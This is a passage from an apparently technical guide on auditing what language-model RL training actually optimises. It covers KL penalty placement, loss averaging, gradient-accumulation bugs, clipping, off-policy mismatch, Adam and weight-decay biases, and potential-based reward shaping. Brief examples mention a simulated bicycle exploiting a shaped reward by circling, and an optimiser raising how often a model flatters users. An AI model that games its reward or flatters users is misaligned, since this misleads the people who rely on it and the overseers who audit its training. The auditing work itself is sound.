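Here `detach` makes the program treat the second copy as a constant. The factor's gradient is ∇log π, which supplies the missing part. The factor never changes the logged value, so an auditor comparing k3 with the repaired version on the same answers would see identical numbers.

The log can mislead in simpler ways too. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that the k1 estimator can be negative, although a true KL cannot. In the example above, k1 would be negative for about one in five batches of eight answers. The k3 estimator is never negative, but the paper shows that its variance can be unbounded.

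### Penalties on tokens and on whole answers

GRPO code applies the penalty to one token at a time, but an early token also affects which tokens come later. If a model opens with a word that is likely under the reference and then writes 500 tokens that are very unlikely under it, a token-by-token penalty barely affects the opening word. In the gradient of the KL for the whole answer, each token's penalty is the sum of its own ℓ and the ℓ of every later token.

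Tang and Munos regard the token-by-token version as an incomplete gradient. Zhang and Ba prefer it for reasoning models, because answers are long, rewards are reliable, and they see little benefit in penalizing a token for everything that follows. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* agrees with Tang and Munos, but argues that the program should add the penalty for later tokens only after computing the advantages.

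GRPO standardises the whole reward, including any penalty in it. When all eight answers to a question are right, every advantage should be zero. But if the program first subtracts β times each answer's k1, the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their standard deviation scales those differences up to a standard deviation of about one. β cancels apart from the effect of the small constant ε, so halving it would change almost nothing on that question. The paper reports that training collapsed with this arrangement. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the intended penalty only if the program doesn't rescale rewards within the group.

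### What happens in real runs

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. They sampled five answers per question and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They computed each answer's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other four answers, without rescaling.

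| Arrangement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus a forward-KL term | Partial or full collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

The stable runs with k1 in the loss performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the derivation predicts. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra noise caused the instability.

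They then compared the two stable arrangements and found that k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss for both models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative improvement was 6.21% on two maths tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 15.94% on maths and 3.65% on science. In a separate Qwen run, using k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also outperformed k3 in the loss alone.

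This is decent evidence that the arrangement matters, but weaker evidence that the correct gradient explains the difference. k1 in the reward penalises whole answers and k3 in the loss penalises tokens, so the comparison changes the unit being penalised as well as the gradient. Scores also fell as β rose, so an arrangement that penalises more strongly at the same β would look worse for that reason alone. A third model did best with no penalty on a code-reasoning task.

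Tang and Munos's experiments fit the pattern in the two-answer example. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and β = 0.001, k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL as the correct gradient. Tang and Munos also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the KL is the entire objective and starts out large. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL in this task, while k3 reduced it very little.

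*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared k1, k2 and k3 in the loss on Sudoku, using models that fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The reward collapsed to zero with k1, stayed low with k3 and rose steadily with k2. k3 probably failed for a different reason here, since Ou and colleagues applied it to whole answers, where e^(−ℓ) can be enormous.

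An auditor needs to find which KL estimator a run used and where it was applied, because a description such as "used a KL penalty with β = 0.05" specifies neither. In verl, a widely used training library, Shah and colleagues get the intended gradient with `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, which puts the penalty in the reward, and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`, which selects the estimator.

### Averaging over answers or over tokens

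GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and the program then has to combine thousands of token losses into one number. Two common ways of doing this look almost the same in code:

- Per answer: `((token_loss * mask).sum(1) / mask.sum(1)).mean()`
- Per token: `(token_loss * mask).sum() / mask.sum()`

The mask is 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for padding. The first line, which follows the original GRPO formula, averages within each answer and then across answers. Each token in an answer with N tokens and advantage Z then has weight Z/N in the update. Tokens in shorter answers therefore get more weight, which favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

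The effect can be strong enough to reward a wrong answer. Suppose the model gives one of three answers to a question and has a separate logit for each. The table shows the average push on each logit when the advantage is +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The last two columns use different units, so only the signs and the proportions within a column matter.

| Answer | Probability | Tokens | Dividing by a constant | Averaging per answer |
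|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.25 | 2,000 | +0.188 | +0.040 |
| Wrong, short | 0.375 | 200 | −0.094 | −0.062 |
| Wrong, long | 0.375 | 2,000 | −0.094 | +0.022 |

With per-answer averaging, the short wrong answer loses probability so quickly that the long wrong answer gains some of it. If the right answer had 200 tokens instead, the long wrong answer would also lose probability, but only about a third as fast as the short one. This effect caused the drift towards longer wrong answers in the R1-Zero-like runs mentioned earlier. Because the update no longer depends only on p, an auditor can't use the h(p) formula without knowing how long the answers are.

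*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes training a model with a brief mode and a long mode, using per-token averaging. Per-answer averaging would have weakened the gradients for tokens in the long mode, although that mode handles the hardest problems. Answer length still has some effect with per-token averaging, because a long answer increases the total number of tokens that the program divides by. Dividing by a constant avoids this.

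### The gradient-accumulation error

Averaging can also go wrong in *gradient accumulation*, which is used when a batch doesn't fit in memory. The program splits the batch into mini-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds up the gradients before updating the model. This should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once.

In October 2024, Daniel and Michael (2024), who maintain the fine-tuning library Unsloth, explained in *Bugs in LLM Training* why gradient accumulation often didn't match training on the full batch. The usual code averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If one mini-batch has 10 answer tokens and another has 100, every token should have a weight of 1/110, but this code gives each token a weight of 1/20 in the first and 1/200 in the second. With one answer per mini-batch, this is the same as averaging per answer, even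 if the developer asked for an average over tokens. With larger mini-batches, an answer's weight also depends on which other answers share its mini-batch.

Splitting a batch into pieces to save memory changes the objective. Daniel and Michael kept the total batch at 16 and varied the number of pieces. Training loss rose with the number of pieces. When they removed the division, the loss curves coincided, so the division was the cause. The distance between the final weights and those from a run with no splitting also grew with the number of pieces, from 0.0196 to 0.0286. The higher loss doesn't prove that the models were worse, because the program was logging a different average.

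The current documentation from Hugging Face, Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, gives the corrected line:

`loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, labels, reduction="sum") / num_items_in_batch`

The denominator counts tokens across all the mini-batches. If a developer writes a custom loss function and leaves out `num_items_in_batch`, the library divides by the number of mini-batches instead, so a script can still reproduce the error in a corrected library. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the developers of this open post-training recipe instead switched to summing the loss, which gives every token the same weight but makes steps larger when a batch contains more text. They then had to find a suitable learning rate.

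The error outlived the 2024 fixes. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found it in OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, and in versions of verl from before November 2025. They also found a second accumulation bug, in a library called DeepSpeed. When DeepSpeed kept the optimiser in ordinary memory to save space on the GPU, only the first mini-batch's gradient reached it. Their supervised fine-tuning runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B separate the two:

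| Fixes applied | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| DeepSpeed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both | 54.0 ± 0.2 |

The averaging error changed the objective but lowered test scores by less than a point, about as much as scores vary between runs. The DeepSpeed bug lowered them by about five points, although it probably left the objective almost unchanged. The first mini-batch is as good a sample as any other, so the average update would point in much the same direction but be smaller and noisier. A drop in test scores is therefore a poor indication of whether the objective changed. Several published methods looked better than they were because their developers compared them with models trained with these bugs.

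### Clipping

Programs often reuse a batch of rollouts for several updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, and clipping limits how much the program can keep learning from them. The usual code is:

`ratio = torch.exp(logp - old_logp)`

`loss = -torch.min(ratio * adv, ratio.clamp(1 - eps, 1 + eps) * adv)`

The ratio is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the program collected the batch. With eps at 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% in a good answer or fallen by more than 20% in a bad one.

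If the trainer computes both probabilities in the ratio, every ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping has no effect. An auditor can therefore ignore the clipping line if the run makes only one update per batch. In later updates, a token stops contributing to the gradient of the clipped objective once its ratio passes its limit. Zhang (2026) notes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that this biases the update.

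Clipping holds back rare tokens in good answers more than common ones, because it limits the relative change in a token's probability. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before its gradient disappears, while one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 and one at 0.9 can never reach the limit. This makes it harder for the model to learn unusual steps that worked.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper clipping limit for this reason. Verma (2026) reports in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, that DAPO beat an earlier DeepSeek-style run on a maths competition in half as many training steps. DAPO also changed which questions the program trains on, so we can't attribute the improvement to clipping alone.

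### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Large runs usually use one program to write answers quickly and another to compute gradients. Zhang points out that the two assign different probabilities to the same text even when their parameters are identical. Many runs are also *asynchronous*, meaning the sampler keeps writing answers with an older checkpoint while the trainer updates the model. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) identifies the reuse of batches as another reason the answers come from a different policy than the one being trained.

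The average of ∇log π over answers from the sampler's policy μ is no longer zero. Suppose the trainer gives A a probability of 0.8, as before, but the sampler gives it 0.78. The average is then 0.78 × 0.2 − 0.22 × 0.8 = −0.02. Adding the same constant to every reward now changes the average update, pulling the trainer towards the sampler. Subtracting the group's average reward removes most of this effect.

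k1 in the loss goes the other way. It lowers the probability of every sampled answer, and with a mismatch those reductions no longer cancel, so the trainer moves away from the sampler. This may be part of the reason why Shah and colleagues found k1 in the loss unstable in asynchronous runs as well.

Multiplying each answer's weight by π(y)/μ(y), the ratio of the trainer's probability for the answer to the sampler's, restores the intended average. However, small differences compound across tokens. If the trainer makes each token 0.1% more likely than the sampler does, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer is about 2.7. Weights for whole answers are therefore very noisy, so developers often correct each token separately or clip the ratios, both of which leave some bias.

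*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that the best policy stays unchanged under such updates only if the program either weights whole answers at that point or combines a KL penalty with a particular baseline. The second option works because, at the best policy for a KL-penalised reward, reward minus βℓ is the same number for every answer. If the program subtracts that number, every weight is zero, regardless of which policy generated the answers.

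Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs support using some penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle at three high levels of asynchrony, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. These runs combine old checkpoints with whatever numerical mismatch the software had, so they don't show how much the mismatch contributes alone.

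An auditor can check in the code where `old_logp` comes from. If the sampler recorded it, the ratio corrects for at least some of the mismatch. If the trainer recomputed it, the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update and the log shows no sign of a problem, even though the answers still came from μ. The size of the mismatch depends on numerical details of both programs and their hardware, so an auditor can't get it from the source code. An auditor who has the rollouts, the sampler's recorded probabilities and the matching checkpoint can measure it by running the trainer over the same text.

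## Updates that follow no objective, and what the optimiser adds

The h(p) formula works because the average update it describes is the gradient of some function. Training code can also push the parameters in a definite direction at every point when no function has those directions as its gradient, and such a run has no effective objective to recover.

### The symmetry test

Suppose a model has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and the expected update has components F₁ and F₂. If F is the gradient of a smooth function J, then F₁ = ∂J/∂θ₁ and F₂ = ∂J/∂θ₂. Differentiating J by θ₁ and then θ₂ gives the same result as the reverse order, so

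∂F₁/∂θ₂ = ∂F₂/∂θ₁

With more parameters, this must hold for every pair, so J exists if and only if the matrix of derivatives is symmetric everywhere. The update h′(p)∇p meets this condition, and so does its sum over many questions.

### Nota and Thomas's counterexample

Many reinforcement-learning tasks, such as playing a game, have several steps. Developers often use a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its value. The correct gradient of the discounted return (the discounted sum of rewards) uses γ twice. It discounts later rewards when crediting an action, and it multiplies the whole term for step t by γᵗ. Most code leaves out the factor γᵗ. Nota and Thomas (2020) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. They revised the paper in October 2026 and kept the original counterexamples.

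Their first example has two decisions. The agent continues past the first with probability σ(θ₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)), and otherwise the episode ends with no reward. If it continues, it earns a reward of 1 with probability σ(θ₂). The expected update is

F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) and F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

F₁ contains γ because the reward arrives one step after the first decision. F₂ doesn't, because the code omits the discount for the second decision coming one step late. The cross-derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ by (1−γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). This difference is positive everywhere when γ is below 1, so the update fails the test at every point.

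At γ = 0.9 and θ = (0, 0), σ is 0.5 and σ′ is 0.25:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the discounted return | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| The update | 0.1125 | 0.1250 |
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | 0.1250 | 0.1250 |

The cross-derivatives are 0.05625 and 0.0625. Because they differ, no function has these slopes. Suppose we raise the first probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and then do the same for the second. Adding up the slopes along the way gives a total of 0.54. If we raise the second probability first, we reach the same point but the total is 0.524.

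Failing the test rules out an exact objective, but a run can still make progress. In this example, the update is the gradient of the undiscounted return with its first component multiplied by 0.9, so every small step raises both returns.

Nota and Thomas's second example has a worse outcome. One parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B in every state, and γ is 0. An agent that always chooses A earns 1, then −2, then 100. One that always chooses B earns −1, then 2, then −100. The update credits each decision only with its immediate reward, so the first decision pushes towards A with strength 2p(1−p) and the second pushes towards B with strength 4p(1−p). The push towards B is twice as strong at every value of p, so with exact updates the policy approaches always choosing B, which gives the worst possible discounted return, −1, and the worst possible undiscounted return,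 −99.

This update does have an objective, because with only one parameter there are no cross-derivatives that could be unequal. The update is the gradient of −2p, so an auditor could recover the effective objective exactly and would find that increasing it lowers both returns. A discount factor of zero is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say similar examples exist at 0.99 or higher when tasks are long enough. The example also needs different states to share a parameter, as they do in any neural network.

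Nota and Thomas also reviewed the papers behind eight algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library. All eight implementations left out the outer discount factor, and only one paper acknowledged the omission. Two papers, on A3C and ACKTR, made false claims about which gradient their algorithms follow, and Nota and Thomas judged claims in several others misleading or overstated. The revised version of their paper adds that the complete algorithms differ in other ways, so the counterexample doesn't automatically apply to each of them. An auditor should still derive the update from the code, even if a well-known paper states its objective.

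### Language-model runs

The update is a true gradient when γ = 1, or when each episode has only one step and there is nothing to discount. Much language-model training is effectively one-step. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that when GRPO uses a single score per answer, its advantage is constant across the tokens. We can therefore treat the whole answer as one action. The counterexample becomes relevant when γ is below 1 and developers reward intermediate steps or train agents over several turns.

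Not all policy-gradient algorithms for language models optimise the expected reward of a whole trajectory, although *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes them that way. GRPO's h(p) is a different objective, and two common choices from the previous section fail the symmetry test even without discounting.

- *Token-by-token KL penalties.* Suppose θ₁ controls an answer's first token and θ₂ its second. Changing θ₁ changes how often the model reaches a given second choice, and so usually changes the penalty's push on θ₂. But θ₂ has no effect on the penalty's push on θ₁, because the first token pays only for its own divergence. This is the same as using γ = 0 for the penalty.
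- *Averaging per answer after subtracting the group's average reward.* In the earlier example with one right answer and two wrong ones, raising the right answer's logit changes the push on the short wrong answer's logit at a rate of −0.039. The reverse rate is −0.007. If the program subtracted a fixed number c instead of the group's average, the run would have an objective again, namely the average of (reward − c) divided by answer length.

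The original GRPO formula includes both choices, so a run that exactly follows it generally has no effective objective in the strict sense. An auditor can still calculate the expected update and check which answers it favours.

### Known end points without an objective

An update without an objective can still lead somewhere predictable. The standard example is *temporal-difference learning*, which trains a model to predict future reward. In its simplest form, TD(0), the program sees a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, and adjusts its prediction V(s) in proportion to

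r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a system visits three states in a loop and the program stores one prediction for each. The prediction for state 2 affects the update to state 1, because state 2 comes next, but the prediction for state 1 doesn't affect the update to state 2. With γ = 0.9, the two cross-derivatives of the average update are 0.3 and 0. They would be equal if the average update were the gradient of a function. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) uses the same test to show that TD(0) with a linear model isn't the gradient of any function.

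In *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, Liu and Olshevsky (2020) explain why the method works anyway. For linear models, they write the average update as −B(θ − θ*), where θ* is the point the updates converge to. B may not be symmetric, but its symmetric part, (B + Bᵀ)/2, defines a bowl-shaped function with its minimum at θ*. The rest of B only moves the parameters at right angles to the direction of θ*, so the update makes as much progress towards θ* as half the bowl's gradient would. Much of the usual proof that gradient descent converges therefore still applies.

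The bowl adds the errors in the predictions to the errors in the differences between successive predictions. An auditor can't read the bowl off the loss, because the bowl's formula contains θ*. The result depends on the model being linear, and temporal-difference learning can diverge with nonlinear models such as neural networks.

*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) points out that each temporal-difference update is a gradient step on a squared error whose target, r + γV(s′), is held fixed for that step. The next step has a new target and therefore a new loss. Nota and Thomas make a similar point about methods that optimise a loss on a fixed batch of rollouts. Each batch has a loss, but that doesn't guarantee a single objective for the whole run.

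Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, suggests treating the discounted policy gradient update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. The error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the two-decision example at θ = (0, 0), it is 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125 in the first component and zero in the second. Nota proves that the usual guarantees of gradient ascent hold if γ rises towards 1 at least as fast as the step size shrinks.

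This reasonably describes a run with γ close to 1, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. The constant in the bound can be very large when episodes are long, and the convergence proof doesn't cover a run that keeps γ fixed below 1. The proof also assumes a smoothness condition that Nota says standard neural networks rarely satisfy.

### Adam's rescaling

So far, the parameters have moved by the gradient times a step size. Most language-model training instead uses *Adam* or a close relative. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by

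η · m / (√v + ε)

Under Adam, a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.01 and one with a steady gradient of 1 both move by about η per step. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant also changes almost nothing, because m and √v scale by the same factor. For example, the factor of 1 − 1/M from subtracting a group average mostly disappears.

Adam usually fails the symmetry test even when the loss is an ordinary function. If v stays fixed, Adam multiplies each component of the gradient by a different positive number, as in the two-decision example. Without gradient noise, this changes the path the parameters take more than where they end up. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) proves convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, under suitable conditions.

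Noise can also change where the optimiser ends up. Suppose the loss is the average of (θ − x)², where x is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise. The minimum is at the mean, θ = 1. If Adam has no memory and sees one data point at a time, it moves θ a fixed distance toward each point. Nine in ten points are 0, so θ ends up near 0. Memory weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, because a rare large gradient raises both m and v, so Adam scales the gradient down as soon as it arrives.

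*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) proves that for this loss and data with two possible values, Adam reaches the minimum at every batch size if and only if the data are symmetric. Otherwise it can settle at a zero of the Adam vector field, which is the average direction of Adam's steps at a given point, as defined in *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024). For a broader class of bowl-shaped losses, *Adam symmetry theorem* bounds the displacement from the minimum by a constant times (1 − β₂)/M, where M is now the batch size and β₂ sets how long past gradients influence v.

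With M = 32 and β₂ = 0.95, that factor is 1/640. Ignoring constants, Dereich and colleagues estimate that the bias exceeds the ordinary error from noisy steps only when the learning rate is below about 0.0000024. With β₂ = 0.999, the threshold is about one billionth. The database-hint run had a learning rate of 0.0000098, so this bias was probably not its main source of error.

The bias could matter more on hard questions, where right answers are rare and produce occasional large gradients. Adam might then give those answers slightly less influence than the loss does. Dereich and colleagues' simulations use one-parameter problems, so they don't show how large the effect is in a language model. The bias should also shrink as the noise disappears. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) proves that Adam converges to a neighbourhood of critical points in general, and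 to exact critical points under a condition that models able to fit every example can satisfy.

### Weight decay

*Weight decay* shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ is the decay coefficient. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows that the two differ under Adam, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. The paper's alternative, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately.

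*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if AdamW converges without gradient noise, under mild conditions on its settings, it reaches a candidate solution to the problem of minimising the original loss while keeping every parameter between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. At convergence, m/√v must equal −λθ for each parameter θ, where m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. If the gradient isn't zero, m/√v is +1 or −1 and the parameter sits exactly at a limit, so any parameter strictly inside the limits must have zero gradient.

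Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, compare what separate weight decay does under several optimisers:

| Optimiser | Problem it appears to solve |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² |
| Lion | Loss, with every parameter at most 1/λ in size |
| AdamW | Probably the same as Lion |
| Muon | Loss, with each weight matrix's largest stretching factor at most 1/λ |

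*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reaches the same kind of result by examining where Muon-type optimisers can converge. Chen and colleagues' own method shrinks a parameter only when the optimiser is already moving it towards zero. This keeps the original loss as the objective, and it lowered the final validation loss of language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters.

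These constraints describe where a long run could end, so they may have little bearing on a short fine-tuning run. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and λ = 0.01, a thousand steps of decay shrink each parameter by about 0.01%. If λ is 0.1, the limit is 10, far larger than most weights in a language model. With noisy gradients, however, the average of m/√v is usually much smaller than 1, so decay can balance the updates well inside the limit.

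### Step size and gradient noise

Even plain gradient descent doesn't exactly follow the slope of its loss, because it computes the slope once per step and then moves in a straight line, while the slope can change along the way. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) work out which loss would lead to the same points as these steps if its slope were followed continuously.

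Rolling down a loss C for time η changes the parameters by

−η∇C + (η²/2)H∇C

plus smaller terms, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A gradient step has only the first term. To cancel the second, the modified loss needs an extra term whose gradient is (η/2)H∇C, and that term is (η/4)‖∇C‖². For C = θ²/2 with η = 0.1, a step from θ = 1 lands at 0.9. Rolling down C leads to 0.9048, while rolling down the modified loss leads to 0.9003.

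Training on small batches adds another effect. Smith and colleagues average over all the orders in which a program could visit its batches during one pass through the data, and find that the modified loss is

C + (η/4) × the average of ‖∇C_k‖² over batches

where C_k is the loss on batch k. This penalises places where the batches pull in different directions. The minimum can therefore move, unless the model can fit every example at once. When Smith and colleagues explicitly added the penalty to runs with small learning rates, test accuracy improved, which supports the analysis.

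The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. It also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps generating new answers.

For Adam, the correction often has the opposite sign. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, find that, without batch noise, its size depends mainly on

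(η/2) · [(1+β₁)/(1−β₁) − (1+β₂)/(1−β₂)]

times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, where β₁ sets how long m remembers. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the coefficient is −990η, so the correction works against reducing the gradient. With β₂ = 0.95, it is only −10η. In Cattaneo and colleagues' image-classification experiments, models generalised worse when the predicted effect was stronger.

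Noise can also decide which of several equally good solutions a run reaches. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) analyses training with Adam on noisy labels, near a connected set of solutions that all minimise the loss. Adam keeps drifting along the set until a particular measure of curvature stops changing. This result doesn't contradict Cattaneo and colleagues' result, because they study noise-free training over the whole run.

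### Whether these effects belong in the effective objective

Taken literally, the definition implies that almost no Adam run has an effective objective, because Adam's rescaling breaks the symmetry. The definition is more useful when applied to the average gradient that the program passes to the optimiser, with the optimiser's effects described separately. Two runs with the same grader, data and loss then have the same effective objective, even if one has a larger learning rate.

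An explicit penalty on the parameters, including weight decay under plain gradient descent, belongs in the objective. The limits AdamW places on the parameters are better described as a constraint, but only if there is reason to think the run was long enough for them to matter. The corrections for step size and noise are properties of the algorithm, because they change with the learning rate and batch size and disappear as the steps become very small.

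An auditor usually wants to know what the developers' grader and training code rewarded, and would gain little from including those corrections, because the recovered objective would then change whenever someone adjusted the learning rate. The case for including them is that a modified loss can predict the path of a run more accurately than the original loss.

The optimiser can change which behaviours a run produces even when the grader and the effective objective stay the same. Suppose the gradient for accuracy is (1, 0.1), and the gradient for how often the model flatters users is (−0.1, 0.5). A plain gradient step on accuracy changes flattery in proportion to −0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05, so flattery falls. After many steps with this same accuracy gradient, Adam moves both parameters by the same amount, which changes flattery in proportion to −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, so flattery rises. To work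 out the effect of a step, an auditor therefore needs the optimiser's running averages as well as the gradient.

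## Different rewards that lead to the same training result

Under GRPO, a grader that gives 1 and 0 leads to the same updates as one that gives 5 and 3. Reward functions can differ much more than this and still have the same best policy, or even produce the same updates. Developers sometimes rely on this when they add rewards for intermediate progress to speed up learning without changing what the model ends up doing. Different reward code therefore may not imply a different objective, and an auditor can't detect some differences between rewards from the results of a run.

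### Potential shaping

Adding rewards for progress, which researchers call *reward shaping*, can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a cyclist on a row of positions with a goal worth 100 at one end. Every move costs 1. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the cyclist does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

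The cyclist's problem disappears if each backward move also costs an extra 3. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ can be almost any function of the state. Under the theorem, exactly the same policies are optimal before and after the change.

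To prove this, add up the extra rewards over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each step as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

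Ng and colleagues also proved that potential shaping is the only extra reward that is safe to add for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. Suppose the total extra reward F(s, a, s′) collected from each state onwards is the same for every route, and call that total −Φ(s). A step from s to s′ must then satisfy F − γΦ(s′) = −Φ(s), which is the potential form. So if F doesn't have that form, two routes from the same state must collect different totals. Someone could then build an environment in which the route that collects more extra reward is the worse one, but by less than the difference in totals, so that adding F reverses the choice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the result with the same qualification about the designer's knowledge, and also allows for rescaling the reward.

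In a known environment, many other additions to the reward also leave the best policy unchanged. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a designer could add 0.5 for wrong answers. Giving the right answer would still be the best policy, even though this addition isn't potential shaping. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that additions like this exist in any non-trivial environment. In general, the best actions in each state must remain equally good and all other actions must remain worse.

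Two rewards with the same best policy can still lead to different training results. Forbes and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. They tested four methods of adding exploration bonuses that in theory leave the best policy unchanged. Their own method outperformed an agent that simply received the bonus, but the three earlier methods did not. Real runs usually stop well before reaching an optimum, so an auditor should check whether two rewards produce the same updates as well as whether they have the same best policy.

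### The end of an episode

If an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing when and where to finish. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this also applies when the program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

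They also show that this condition is easy to break. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step breaks it, because this is the same as giving every state the potential c/(γ−1), including terminal states, where the potential should be zero.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent can either finish now for a reward of 1, or wait one step without reward and then finish for 1. A bonus of 0.5 per step corresponds to a potential of −5 everywhere.

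| Reward | Return from finishing now | Return from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.9 |
| With 0.5 added to every step | 1.5 | 1.85 |
| With potential −5, but 0 at the end | 6 | 5.9 |

The bonus makes waiting the better choice. Setting the terminal potential to zero adds 5 to the final step instead of 0.5, which restores the original difference of 0.1.

Bahrpeyma notes that the leftover term only has to be independent of the agent's actions, so the convention of setting it to zero is always sufficient but not always necessary. In Klassen's example, the goal has a potential of 9, which does no harm because there is no discounting and the goal is the only state where an episode can end.

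Some programs also change the potential during training, for example by basing it on the model's latest estimates. The sum still telescopes if the program uses the potential of s at the time the agent left s and the potential of s′ at the time the agent arrived there. It may not telescope if the program stores old steps and later recomputes the potential for only one of the two states in each step.

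Potentials that depend on the action as well as the state can also change which policy is best. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) prove that this can happen with a published method that learns such a potential from a person's advice, even if the potential starts at zero. The method's developers had believed that starting at zero prevented it. The potential shifts the values of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to correct for it when choosing an action. The correction kept the best policy unchanged, but good advice then no longer made learning faster. An auditor who finds code labelled "potential-based" therefore still has to check what the potential depends on and what value it takes at the end.

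### Shaping and initial values

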